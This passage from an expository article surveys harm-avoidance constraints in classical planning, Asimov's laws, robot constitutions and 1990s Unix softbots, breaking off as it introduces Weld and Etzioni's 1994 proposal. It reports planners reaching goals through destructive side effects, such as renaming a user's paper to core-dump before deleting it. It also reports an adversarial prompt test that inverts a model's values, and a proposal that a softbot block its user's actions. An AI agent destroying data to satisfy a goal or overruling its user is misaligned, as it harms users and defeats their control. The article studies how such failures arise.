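# Harm avoidance constraints in softbot and classical planning research

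## How a classical planner works and what its goals leave out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that work out a course of action in advance. Such a program, called a planner, takes a description of the world, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Harm avoidance constraints limit what else that sequence may do to the world. They became a practical matter in the early 1990s, when researchers built softbots, software agents that planned and issued their own Unix commands. In the best-known proposal, *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) of the University of Washington described constraints that no step of a plan may break, even to carry out a direct order.

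A directory holds two files, draft.txt with the new text of a thesis and thesis.txt with the old text. The user wants the new text to be named thesis.txt, so they use the Unix operation rename. If another file already has the new name, the Unix standard requires the system to remove that entry and give the name to the first file (The Open Group, 2024). If the old file had no other name and no program has it open, the system frees its space and nobody can reach the old file again.

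### States, actions and goals

The usual way of writing down a planning problem goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described its design in *STRIPS* while the program was still being built for the institute's robot research. Its world models contained formulas of first-order logic. Later researchers mostly settled on a simpler form, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues stated compactly in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). In this form, a planning problem has four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩.

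F is a finite set of fluents, facts that actions can make true or false. Call the new text N and the old text O. With three possible names (draft, thesis and backup) there are six fluents of the form named(N, draft), and two more, readable(N) and readable(O), record whether anyone can still open each file. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and every fluent outside the set is false. Eight fluents allow 2⁸ = 256 states, including some that no real disk could be in, such as those where both files have the same name. I is the initial state:

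I = {named(N, draft), named(O, thesis), readable(N), readable(O)}

A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, an add list of fluents it makes true, and a delete list of fluents it makes false. For the rename the user has in mind, these are:

- Preconditions: named(N, draft)
- Add list: named(N, thesis)
- Delete list: named(N, draft), named(O, thesis), readable(O)

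The planner predicts the result of an action *a* in a state *s* by removing the action's delete list from *s* and then inserting its add list, which gives (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). In this example, the result is {named(N, thesis), readable(N)}.

The goal G is also a set of fluents, and a state satisfies G if it contains all of them. A plan is any sequence of actions that can run from the initial state and ends in a state that satisfies G. The user's order becomes G = {named(N, thesis)}. The final state contains that fluent, so the single rename is a correct plan even though it destroys the old thesis.

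### Effects that depend on the situation

The delete list above is correct only if the old text is still named thesis.txt. If somebody had already moved the old text to backup.txt, the same rename would not harm it, but the description would still mark it unreadable. One remedy is to write two actions, one for when the new name is free and one for when it is in use. A neater remedy is a conditional effect, "when C, then E", where C describes the world just before the action and E describes the world just after.

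In 1992 Penberthy and Weld, in *UCPOP*, presented a planner that handled conditional effects along with effects that range over all objects of a kind. It used a subset of ADL, an action language by Edwin Pednault that is richer than STRIPS. In that style one description covers every rename of a file *f* from name *m* to a different name *n*. The precondition is named(f, m). Afterwards *f* has the name *n* and no longer has the name *m*. For every other file *g*, when named(g, n) was true beforehand, *g* loses the name and stops being readable. (This assumes one name per file. Unix permits several, and a file with a second name would survive.)

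So the model can be quite exact about the damage. Nothing about the overwriting is hidden from the planner.

### Working backwards from the goal

A planner could search forwards, trying every action that can run in the initial state, then every action that can run after that. In a directory of any size this fans out at once, since almost every file permits a rename to almost any name. Regression runs the other way. It starts from the goal and works out what must be true before a given action so that the goal is true after it. For a plain STRIPS action that deletes nothing in G, the answer is

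Pre(a) ∪ (G \ Add(a))

that is, the action's own preconditions plus whatever part of the goal the action does not itself supply. Applied to the rename, this gives

{named(N, draft)} ∪ ({named(N, thesis)} \ {named(N, thesis)}) = {named(N, draft)}

The initial state contains named(N, draft), so the search ends with a one-step plan. Regression uses the delete list only to check whether the action would undo part of the goal. Neither named(O, thesis) nor readable(O) is part of the goal, so the search does not take the old text O into account.

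Suppose the user had included readable(O) in the goal. With the plain delete list, regression through this action would fail, because the action always makes readable(O) false. With the conditional description, regression produces the conditions {named(N, draft), readable(O), not named(O, thesis)}. The last condition is false in the initial state, so the planner must add earlier steps that leave the old text readable but no longer named thesis.

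### Subgoals, causal links and threats

UCPOP is a partial-order planner. Planners of this kind reason backwards this way but order steps only when they have to. They begin with two dummy steps, *start*, whose effects are the facts of the initial state, and *finish*, whose preconditions are the goal. Every precondition that nothing yet supports is an open subgoal.

The planner picks an open subgoal and finds a step that makes it true, either one already in the plan or a new one. It then adds a causal link, a record of which step supplies the fact and which step needs it. If the supplying step is new, the planner adds its preconditions to the open subgoals. The planner is done when no subgoal is open and no link is threatened.

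A threat to a link is a third step that could come between the step that supplies a fact and the step that uses it, and make the fact false. Suppose the user asks for the new text under the name thesis.txt and the old text under the name backup.txt. The planner adds a step to rename each file. Renaming the old file depends on named(O, thesis), which *start* supplies. Renaming the new file would make that fact false, so it threatens the link. The planner can remove the threat by ordering the threatening step before the supplier (demotion) or after the step that uses the fact (promotion). Nothing can precede *start*, so the planner must use promotion and put the new file's rename second.

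Ordering the steps does not always remove a threat. If the goal is instead {named(N, thesis), readable(O)}, the planner links readable(O) from *start* to *finish*, because the old text is already readable. Renaming the new file threatens that link, and reordering cannot help because every real step lies between *start* and *finish*. But the threatening effect is conditional and occurs only if the old text is named thesis.txt when the rename runs. The planner can therefore add a subgoal that the old text *not* have that name at that point. This is called confrontation. Moving the old text to backup.txt achieves the subgoal and gives a two-step plan that loses nothing.

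Penberthy and Weld's own example has the same structure. A briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and the goal is to have the briefcase and a dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase also moves everything inside it, including the paycheck, so the planner adds a step that takes the paycheck out. Their program solved the problem in about two thirds of a second and considered 11 partial plans.

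A threat exists only relative to a causal link, and links protect only two kinds of fact: parts of the goal and preconditions of steps in the plan. If the goal omits the paycheck, the paycheck goes to the office. In the thesis example, the user left readable(O) out of the goal, so no link carries that label and the threat check passes. Penberthy and Weld proved that UCPOP is sound, meaning that every plan it returns achieves the goal, and complete, meaning that it can find a plan whenever one exists. The plan that destroys the old thesis meets the soundness guarantee because it achieves the stated goal.

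### The classical assumptions

All of this depends on the simplifying assumptions that define classical planning, which Weld and Etzioni also adopted. They assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action is indivisible and has entirely predictable effects. The list has barely changed since. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a current planning textbook, lists a finite and static world, a single actor, no concurrent actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty.

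A Unix directory meets only some of these conditions. The standard requires rename to be atomic, so no other program can see it half finished. But on a shared machine, other users and programs can also change files. The Open Group warns that another process may change part of a file's path while a rename is under way, with unspecified results. If an agent found no thesis.txt and then renamed its draft to that name, it could overwrite a file that someone had created in the meantime.

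The unrealistic version is more instructive here, though. If every assumption holds, the planner has a record of the old text and its name, and it predicts with certainty that the rename will destroy that text. The loss does not come from ignorance, bad luck or outside interference, so better sensors and a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

### Predicting a change and minding it

The planner has a rule for everything the user did not mention, which can easily be mistaken for a safeguard. When a robot walks across a room, the boxes stay where they were. An earlier system by Cordell Green, which treated planning as theorem proving, needed an explicit axiom for each such non-change and might have to prove after every step that a given box had not moved. Researchers call this the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided much of it by listing in an operator's description only the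 relations it affects. The planner assumes that all others remain valid.

That convention lets the planner conclude that the new text is still readable after the rename. It is a rule for prediction, so it gives the planner no reason to prefer a future in which more things stay the same. The fluent readable(O) is on the delete list, so the planner correctly predicts that it will become false. Only the goal G separates good outcomes from bad ones, and it contains just one fluent.

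Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had already examined this weakness in terms of decision theory. A goal divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, which gives no basis for choosing among plans that all succeed. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that satisfy the goal may differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are, or whether it slipped on a peel, and some are worse than having no bananas.

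They proposed to read a goal as a preference "all else being equal", meaning that an outcome with the goal is at least as good as an otherwise identical outcome without it. This is probably close to what people mean when they give an order, but it leaves a lot unsettled. The destructive rename and the two-step plan with a backup both reach the goal, but all else is not equal because they differ in what happens to the old text, so the goal doesn't rank them. For the same reason, it doesn't rank the destructive rename above doing nothing. If the planner breaks ties by length, as many do, it will choose the one-step plan and lose the file.

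A planner can protect only what its model represents, and Klassen and colleagues suggest this as one reason why classical planning research paid little attention to incomplete objectives. People usually write planning models by hand for a particular task, and often leave out the symbols needed even to describe a side effect. The eight fluents of the thesis example include readable(O) only because the example is about losing a file, and a modeller interested only in names might well have omitted it.

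Adding readable(O) to the goal would protect one file, but the user would have to think of it, and then do the same for every other file worth keeping, with every order. Forbidding every change that the goal does not mention would be too strict, because the rename also removes the name draft.txt and updates the directory's timestamps, so a planner under that rule could not carry out the order. Most of what an action changes is harmless or part of doing the job, but some changes can destroy a year's work. Weld and Etzioni write that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good", and a classical goal has no place to record the difference. This leaves the question of how to tell a planner to reach its goal "and do no damage".

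## Asimov's laws as a specification for machines

Weld and Etzioni took the title of their paper from the three Laws of Robotics of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first published them in the short story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

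A classical planner has only something like the Second Law, with nothing ranked above it.

### A strict order and a weighted one

An engineer could read the laws as a way of ranking options. Each option, including doing nothing, gets three scores: H for harm to people, D for departure from orders and L for damage to the robot. The robot compares options on H first. It looks at D only when options tie on H, and at L only when they tie on both. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by first letter and then by second. Preventing damage to the robot, however severe, can't make up for even the slightest disobedience.

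In a planner, the First Law's ban on injuring people rules out certain actions, and a robot that stands still will nearly always satisfy it. The ban on allowing harm through inaction is more like a goal. It covers harm from any cause, so a robot can violate it by standing still, and in a bad enough situation every available option violates it.

In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy has a weakly worded order to fetch a material that the human crew on Mercury needs. There is danger near the pool where the material is found, and Speedy has an unusually strong drive to protect itself. Asimov's robots weigh the laws against each other, so Speedy ends up running in circles around the pool. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, compares this to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would fetch the material, because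 even a casual order would outrank its own safety.

A toy model shows why the robot's path is a circle. Suppose the order pulls the robot toward the pool with constant strength w, and the danger pushes it back with strength k/x at a distance of x metres. The two balance at x = k/w, which is five metres when k = 10 and w = 2. The robot approaches when it is farther out, where the pull is stronger, and retreats when it is closer. A firmer order with w = 5 would bring it to two metres, so the strength of the order changes the outcome, which could not happen under the strict ranking. The deadlock ends when a man deliberately walks into the same danger, since the First Law outweighs everything else.

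A strict order looks better than weights here, but it has problems too. It would make an expensive robot destroy itself to obey a trivial order. It also works badly under uncertainty. Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk to people, so tiny differences in H would decide almost every choice and orders would hardly matter. Clarke notes that Asimov's robots often cannot act without some risk to a human, so they have to judge how much risk is tolerable. A designer could treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but the laws don't specify that threshold.

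### What a programmer would have to supply

The most obvious gap in the laws is that they do not define harm. In one story, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear. The laws do not define "human being" either. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, recalls a story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human and commit genocide without breaking the laws.

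Asimov's laws do not cover property. Clarke mentions household robots that clear away evidence from a murder scene because nobody ordered them to preserve it. The laws would not forbid overwriting the thesis either, unless losing a year's work counts as harm to its author.

The robot also needs to predict the effects of its actions. In another of Clarke's examples, one robot follows an order to put a chemical in a glass of milk, and a second robot, unaware of this, serves the milk to someone. A character in the novel complains that the First Law covers only what a robot does "to its knowledge". Classical planning avoids this problem by assuming that the planner has complete information.

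Sometimes every option hurts someone. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both grabbing her and leaving her there. In later stories, robots count the people affected, on the grounds that judging each person's worth would take too long. Counting doesn't help when a robot must compare a likely minor injury to one person with an unlikely fatal injury to another. It also fails when two people face equal danger and the robot can save only one. For such ties, Clarke proposes programming the robot to recognise the deadlock and choose arbitrarily.

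The duty to intervene needs a limit. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rescuing workers from brief and fairly harmless exposure to gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots without the First Law's clause against allowing harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. The shortened law permits each decision on its own, because the drop is harmless if the robot then catches the weight, and failing to catch it is only inaction. A planner that checked the whole sequence would predict the injury and reject the plan.

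### More laws, or rules for people

Clarke published his analysis in two parts in *IEEE Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994. He treated the stories as thought experiments about a design. To explain how Asimov's robots behave, he had to add several laws that the stories imply but don't state. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, another requires it to do the job its makers programmed it for, and a third forbids it to help build robots that are free of the laws. Asimov himself had added a "Zeroth Law" in 1985, which protects humanity as a whole. Applying it requires predicting how an action will affect everyone, which is much harder than predicting whether a tractor will hit one person.

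Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. This goes further than his evidence, since fictional counterexamples can discredit one set of laws but not every possible set. He argued more convincingly that a real set of laws would have to come out of a political process and would probably consist of generalities too vague to program.

In 2009 two researchers at American universities proposed replacing all three laws. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the combined system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. They addressed it to people because robots could not reliably recognise humans, and because the law treats a robot as a product, so its owner or maker is liable for the damage. Their second law replaces obedience with responses suited to each person's role, so a robot might ignore a hacker completely. The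 third lets a robot protect itself if it can hand over control smoothly, because clumsy handovers between people and automation had contributed to failures. These rules are sensible for an engineering department, but they give a planner no basis for choosing between two successful plans.

### The laws in working robots

Language models can take rules in plain English, which gave researchers a way to try the laws on real machines. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) described a Google DeepMind system that ran a fleet of mobile robots in four office buildings for seven months and collected about 77,000 trials. The system prompted a language model to propose tasks for each robot, then used a second prompt to filter them. Both prompts contained a "robot constitution", a list of rules that began with a modified version of Asimov's laws.

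The researchers dropped the words "through inaction", saying that their robots had limited agency and that they did not want to bias them towards inaction. The second reason is odd, since the clause requires action. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the other way round. The rules below these were much plainer. The robot was not to attempt tasks involving people or animals, touch sharp or electrical objects, or lift anything heavier than a book. A model can check such rules against a description of the scene without working out what harm is.

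The team tested the constitution in five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Adding its rules raised the number of proposed tasks that were safe and feasible from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50. When the researchers prompted the model to suggest harmful tasks, a filter containing the rules rejected 34 of 36 unsuitable ones, while a filter without them rejected 4. The test removed all the constitution's rules together, so it can't show how much Asimov's contributed. In a more ordinary sample, the filter caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues warn that a prompt does not guarantee safety, and they also relied on force limits, emergency stops and human supervision.

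Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, compared the laws with hundreds of other constitutions. Their ASIMOV benchmark draws on hospital injury reports, science-fiction dilemmas and photographs that an image model had edited to add hazards. For each situation, a model judges whether an instruction violates its constitution, or simply whether it is undesirable if it has no constitution. The score is the share of judgements that match human labels. In a second, adversarial test, the prompt tells the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow any constitution it has. These are results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

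| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Score, normal prompt | Score, adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The laws added only 1.5 points with the normal prompt. On the injury questions alone, they lowered Gemini's score slightly and raised GPT-4 Turbo's. With only the words "Do no harm", the model scored 86.3% on the full benchmark, which suggests that it was using its own definition of harm and that the rules added little. The gap is much larger with the adversarial prompt, but the comparison is uneven because a model without a constitution has only its reversed values to follow.

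A language model wrote the amendments by looking for situations in which a rule fails and then rewriting the rule. In one example, a robot surgeon refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting a patient is an injury, so the rewritten law requires it to minimise harm instead. The amended laws scored lower than the originals in both tests, perhaps because their looser wording left more to the model's own judgement. That would be especially harmful when the prompt had reversed that judgement.

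Models are also better at judging an instruction than at acting within limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave models physical constraints, such as a maximum weight, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that they could safely handle. The models broke the constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The study also tested something close to the duty to act by asking for the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

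Newer planners still don't follow their rules reliably. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) gave a written constitution to Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robot planning model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The model refused 846 of 1,121 unsafe tasks, or about three quarters, but no longer refused some of them after ordinary changes to the scene.

Developers therefore add other protections. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes physical safety measures, AI safeguards, and a new benchmark that tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. Even so, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*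 (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transportation. *LEASH* (2026) proposes a safety layer in which the planner and three separate checks apply the same policy, so that safety doesn't rest on the planner alone.

### A plot device or a list of priorities

Singer, a specialist in military technology, thinks the laws are little more than a plot device. Asimov needed rules that seemed sound but still failed, because his stories were about the failures. Singer also quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who objected that the laws are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?" Much of the money for robotics also came from armed forces, which wanted machines that could kill, would obey only certain people and were expendable.

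The programming objection is weaker now that a designer can paste the laws into a prompt, although doing so does not ensure that a machine will follow them every time. The military objection still stands, and AutoRT's reordering is a milder case of the same disagreement, because its designers did not want obedience to come before the robot's safety either. This disagreement counts against any universal ranking, and it is also a good reason to write the ranking down, so that people can inspect it and change it for a particular machine.

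Sermanet and colleagues argue from the laws' scores that the laws match human preferences well in everyday situations. The scores alone are modest support for the laws, because the model also did well without any rules. The better argument is that the laws forbid a robot to carry out an order by whatever means happen to work, a priority that a classical goal leaves out. Weld and Etzioni kept that priority in their formal version, but had people specify the conditions to protect so that the planner would not have to work out what "harm" means.

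## Softbots for Unix, 1991 to 1994

Weld and Etzioni's group already had a program that could destroy files when the two wrote about agents that do so. Etzioni started the University of Washington's softbot project in the autumn of 1991. About a year later, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal began to circulate *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report on a working softbot called Rodney. Rodney's designers soon had to deal with plans that achieved a goal in the wrong way.

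### Why an operating system

Much planning research of the time used toy problems such as stacking blocks. Robots were the obvious next step, but they are expensive, and a researcher who wants to study planning may end up working on noisy sensors or on how to represent liquids and shapes. A simulated robot avoids these problems but replaces the real world with something simpler. Etzioni and colleagues argued that an operating system gives researchers a real environment at low cost, and that other laboratories can easily copy the software and repeat the experiments.

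A Unix softbot acts through commands that change something, such as mv, which renames or moves a file. It senses through commands that report something, such as ls, which lists the files in a directory. Present-day language-model agents that run shell commands work in much the same way. Softbots operate on real systems, so a mistake can delete someone's file, whereas a simulated robot that drops a block can start again.

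A softbot's user states only the goal, whereas a shell script's author chooses every command and can read them all before running any. The researchers listed several other abilities that would distinguish a true softbot, including learning, understanding manual pages, and cloning itself by logging in to another machine and starting a copy there. Their own softbots had only a few of these abilities.

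### How Rodney worked

Rodney had four main parts. The goal manager took requests from the user and scheduled them. The planner looked for commands that would achieve a goal, and the executor sent them to the Unix shell and interpreted the output. The model manager stored descriptions of the commands and what Rodney had learned about the system.

One sample request was to compress, at midnight, every file larger than 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. The user did not have to say where the files were or how to find them. Rodney could also watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle", or make sure that a group could always read all the files in a shared directory.

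The planner was a modified version of SNLP, a partial-order planner from the same family as UCPOP, so it worked with open subgoals, causal links and threats. Rodney could not treat every fluent missing from its state as false, as a classical planner does, because no agent has a list of every file on every machine it can reach. A file Rodney had no record of might still exist somewhere it had not looked.

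*An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (1992), by Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, presented UWL, a language the group devised for this situation. In UWL a fact can be true, false or unknown. It is unknown if the initial description does not mention it and no later step has changed it.

UWL also distinguishes effects that change the world, marked *cause*, from effects that change only the planner's information, marked *observe*. A cause effect is like an entry on a STRIPS add or delete list. The command wc, which counts the characters, words and lines in a file, has only observe effects. The counts are unknown until wc runs, so its description contains run-time variables, which are placeholders that receive their values during execution. The group had described more than forty Unix commands in this way.

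Goals and preconditions carry labels as well:

- satisfy(P): the planner may achieve P by any means, either by making it true or by observing that it is true already.
- find-out(P): the planner must determine that P is true without changing P in the process.
- hands-off(P): the plan must do nothing that changes P.

The description of wc uses the first two labels. The planner has to find out the file's name and directory, but it only has to satisfy the conditions that the file is readable and that Rodney is in the right directory. If the file's permissions prevent Rodney from reading it, the planner may therefore change them to count the words, and the description doesn't require it to change them back.

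### The file named core-dump

When a Unix program crashes, the system can save a copy of the program's memory in a file called a core dump. These files take up space and few people want them, so deleting them is a natural chore for a softbot. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find the file named core-dump and delete it. The planner first needs a file *f* for which name(f, core-dump) is true, and can then delete *f*.

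If the first part carries the label satisfy, the planner can use any command with a matching effect. It could run ls in one directory after another until the name turns up. Or, if it already knows about a file called paper.tex, it could run a single command:

mv paper.tex core-dump

A file named core-dump now exists, so the planner has achieved its goal. *f* stands for the user's paper, which the next command deletes. Both commands run without error. If the directory also contained a real core dump that Rodney had not noticed, the rename would have destroyed that too.

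The phrase "the file named core-dump" is meant to identify a file that already has that name. Etzioni and colleagues concluded that a planner makes a mistake if it changes some other object to fit such a description. The planner should search for the right object and leave the properties used in the description unchanged until it finds it.

The find-out label prevents Rodney from renaming a file to core-dump when the goal is to find a file with that name. For find-out(name(f, core-dump)), Rodney looks for an observe effect, and renaming has only a cause effect on the name. The planner can't use it, even if it would make a much shorter plan than searching the disk. If no such file exists, the search should fail.

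This protection is narrow. It controls how the planner establishes one fact, but find-out doesn't limit what happens to the right file once Rodney has found it. It also depends on someone having chosen the right label. The classical thesis example has a similar flaw, since the planner destroys a file that the goal doesn't mention. In the core-dump example, however, the goal does mention the condition that goes wrong, and the planner makes it true when the user wanted to know where it was already true.

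### Forbidding a change altogether

A user could stop Rodney from deleting any file by adding a hands-off goal to the request. The example in *Building Softbots for UNIX* amounts to hands-off(file(f)), where *f* can be any file. Deleting a file makes file(f) false for that file, so no acceptable plan can include the deletion. The user does not need to list the files, and the rule covers files that neither the user nor Rodney knows about.

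The goal's strength depends on how the condition and the commands are written. The goal doesn't forbid a command that empties a file, because the file still exists. It rules out a destructive rename only if the description of mv includes the loss of the overwritten file. The goal is also too strict for some jobs. UWL's simple ban has no exception for a file the user wants deleted, so the softbot can't delete the real core dump either.

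A hands-off goal is useful for a particular request, but someone has to remember to include it. Weld and Etzioni's don't-disturb constraints later applied similar bans across requests.

### Why such an agent is hazardous

Rodney's labels dealt with some bad plans, but three of the classical assumptions from the thesis example no longer held. The agent did not know the whole state, other people could change it, and the planner could act before it had a complete plan.

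Incomplete knowledge matters most when a command affects many files at once. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described their newer planner, XII, which was built on UCPOP. Asked to make every file in a directory readable by a group, XII could run `chmod g+r *`, where the asterisk stands for all the files there, without knowing which files those were. This is efficient, but it lets the softbot change the permissions of a file it has never recorded, including one whose owner wanted to keep it private.

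XII could also gather information before acting. The command ls -a lists every file in a directory, so after running it the planner can treat any file not on the list as absent. Golden and colleagues called this local closed-world information. The planner can then make the classical closed-world assumption about that directory while treating the rest of the disk as unknown. They used this information to handle goals about "all files" and to avoid repeating searches, but a planner could also use it to check what a command that acts on many files would affect.

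Even a complete list goes out of date, because people rename and delete files while the softbot is planning. The softbot gave its stored beliefs expiry times and tried to recover from errors caused by wrong information. That helps when a command fails, but a command based on outdated information can also succeed and do harm. If a colleague replaces the core dump with a results file of the same name after Rodney has looked, and Rodney then deletes the file by name, the results are lost without any error.

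Rodney mixed planning with execution by design. On each round it could run one or more steps of its unfinished plan, record the results and carry on planning. It couldn't prepare a separate branch for every possibility, because a softbot exploring an unfamiliar machine can't list the possibilities in advance. It could have guessed and planned again if the guess was wrong, but guessing makes little sense when the task is to locate a file.

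Etzioni and colleagues admitted that executing steps during planning "plays havoc" with the formal guarantees of SNLP, which is sound and complete when it only plans. For example, reordering steps can't remove a threat if the softbot has already run the threatening step.

When a command failed, Rodney backtracked to its most recent choice and tried another option. Backtracking is harmless while the steps exist only in a plan, but it does not restore a deleted file. Discussing rm, the Unix command that deletes files, Golden and colleagues noted that trying one option can make a solvable goal unsolvable. They compared the problem to a story in which a man must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger, and can find out which only by opening one.

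Rodney's designers also wanted it to run continuously. The goal manager periodically checked a list of events and called the planner when one occurred. A request could apply once, until some event, or indefinitely, and a *maintain* goal told Rodney to keep a condition true. Suppose a user orders Rodney to keep every file in a shared directory group-readable, and a co-author later makes one file private on purpose. Rodney would detect the change and make the file group-readable again. The user might have forgotten the order by then, and nobody would be watching the commands.

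### Advice and action

Before Rodney, an AI program called the Unix Consultant answered Unix beginners' questions in ordinary English. When a user asked whether the command rn renames files, it replied that rn is for reading news. It also inferred that the user probably wanted to rename something, and named mv as the right command. But it could not run commands or explore the system.

Etzioni and colleagues noted that the Unix Consultant detected conflicts between a user's goals and its own agenda, and refused to answer questions such as "how do I crash the system?" It only gave advice, so a person still had to type a command before it could do any damage.

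Refusal works well when the request itself is harmful, but a softbot also needs a way to reject a harmful plan for a reasonable request. For example, a request to find and delete a core dump is reasonable, so a filter that examined only the request would allow it. The damage comes from the softbot's plan for carrying out the request, which the user never sees.

### The Internet Softbot

The group soon extended its work from Unix to the Internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a softbot that could transfer files, send mail, log in to other machines and search online directories. Users filled in a form, which the program translated into a logical goal.

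Etzioni and Weld's main example was a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The softbot had to work out which Mitchell the user meant, where the memos were, and how to deliver them. It could query the university's computers for everyone called Mitchell and ask the user to choose if there were several. Etzioni and Weld wanted the interface to be "charitable", treating a request as a clue to what the person wanted. That makes a softbot easier to use, but also gives it more chances to misinterpret a request. A memo sent to the wrong Mitchell is as hard to take back as a deleted file, and the memos might be confidential.

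The article's section on safety compares the softbot to a table saw and identifies its ability to plan as the greatest danger. A sound plan can still do harm, because plans that achieve the same goal can have different side effects. A softbot told to free disk space might delete irreplaceable files. Etzioni and Weld wanted a softbot to be safe, tidy, thrifty and vigilant. It should refuse to make destructive changes, leave things as close as possible to how it found them, limit its use of valuable resources, and block human actions with unintended consequences.

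The last of these would greatly expand the softbot's role, from controlling its own plans to overruling its user. Etzioni and Weld did not say how the softbot should distinguish a mistake from an unusual but deliberate command. They described their formal safety ideas as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented", so the working softbot of 1994 had no general safety system.

In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) reported that the XII planner made up about 25% of the softbot's code, and descriptions of commands and Internet services made up about 30%. The softbot needed many hand-written rules to guide its search, and it rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot. They listed safety systems among the most pressing research problems, and warned that a powerful agent without some guarantee that it would protect its owner's interests would be "more dangerous than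 desirable". They had also dropped the idea of a softbot that moves between machines, because it could already reach other computers remotely and moving might put its user's private goals at risk.

### From find-out to initially

The label find-out does not work well for a simple instruction such as finding the file now named paper.tex and renaming it kr.tex. The softbot must not change the name while it is looking for the file, but it must change the name afterwards. A rule against changing the name does not include the point at which it stops applying.

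Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, introduced a label that includes the time, *initially*, as part of a new language called SADL (Sensory Action Description Language). SADL combined UWL's treatment of sensing with the conditional effects of ADL. The goal initially(P) means that by the end of the plan the agent must know whether P was true when it received the goal. The renaming order becomes:

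initially(name(f, paper.tex)) and satisfy(name(f, kr.tex))

The first part identifies the file by its original name, and the second specifies its final name. Renaming some other file to paper.tex would not help, because that can't change the other file's original name. This also prevents the core-dump mistake. The softbot can still rename the right file once it has identified it, so SADL keeps the useful part of find-out without banning later changes.

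The two labels can also express a tidiness goal. If the planner must learn the initial value of P and satisfy P with that same value at the end, it can change P along the way as long as it changes P back. For example, a softbot could make a protected file readable, count its words and then restore the permissions.

Hands-off goals remained in SADL. *Leap Before You Look*, Golden's 1998 paper on XII's successor PUCCINI, described hands-off as a maintenance goal that forbids the agent to change a given fluent. It was still a label on a goal, so it protected a fluent only if someone included it.

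PUCCINI made such limits more important, because it could run a command before knowing whether the command would have the intended effect, and check afterwards. This is sensible for a search, since a softbot can't know that a directory contains a file until it has listed the directory. But Golden also considered a softbot that has to compress the file aips.tex and does so with compress /papers/*. If aips.tex is in that directory, the plan succeeds, but it also compresses every other file there. Golden recognised that trying things out can be dangerous, and gave the example of guessing the combination of a safe that has an alarm.

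The softbot's languages also made it hard to describe file copying accurately, so a softbot could have a rule against losing a user's work and still lack an accurate description of how to back it up. This made it hard to plan a safer alternative. Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, wrote that the group had never managed to represent the copy command cleanly or accurately, and that tar, which packs many files into one archive, was "out of the question". The difficulty is a version of the frame problem. Planners usually assume that unmentioned facts stay the same, but a copy is a different file, so someone would have to state separately that it has the same text, the same pictures and so on.

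## The 1994 call for a first law: constraints no plan may break

The softbot's goal labels protected a fact only when someone attached them to a particular request. In a 1994 conference paper subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni proposed constraints that a user could state once and the planner would apply to every later request.

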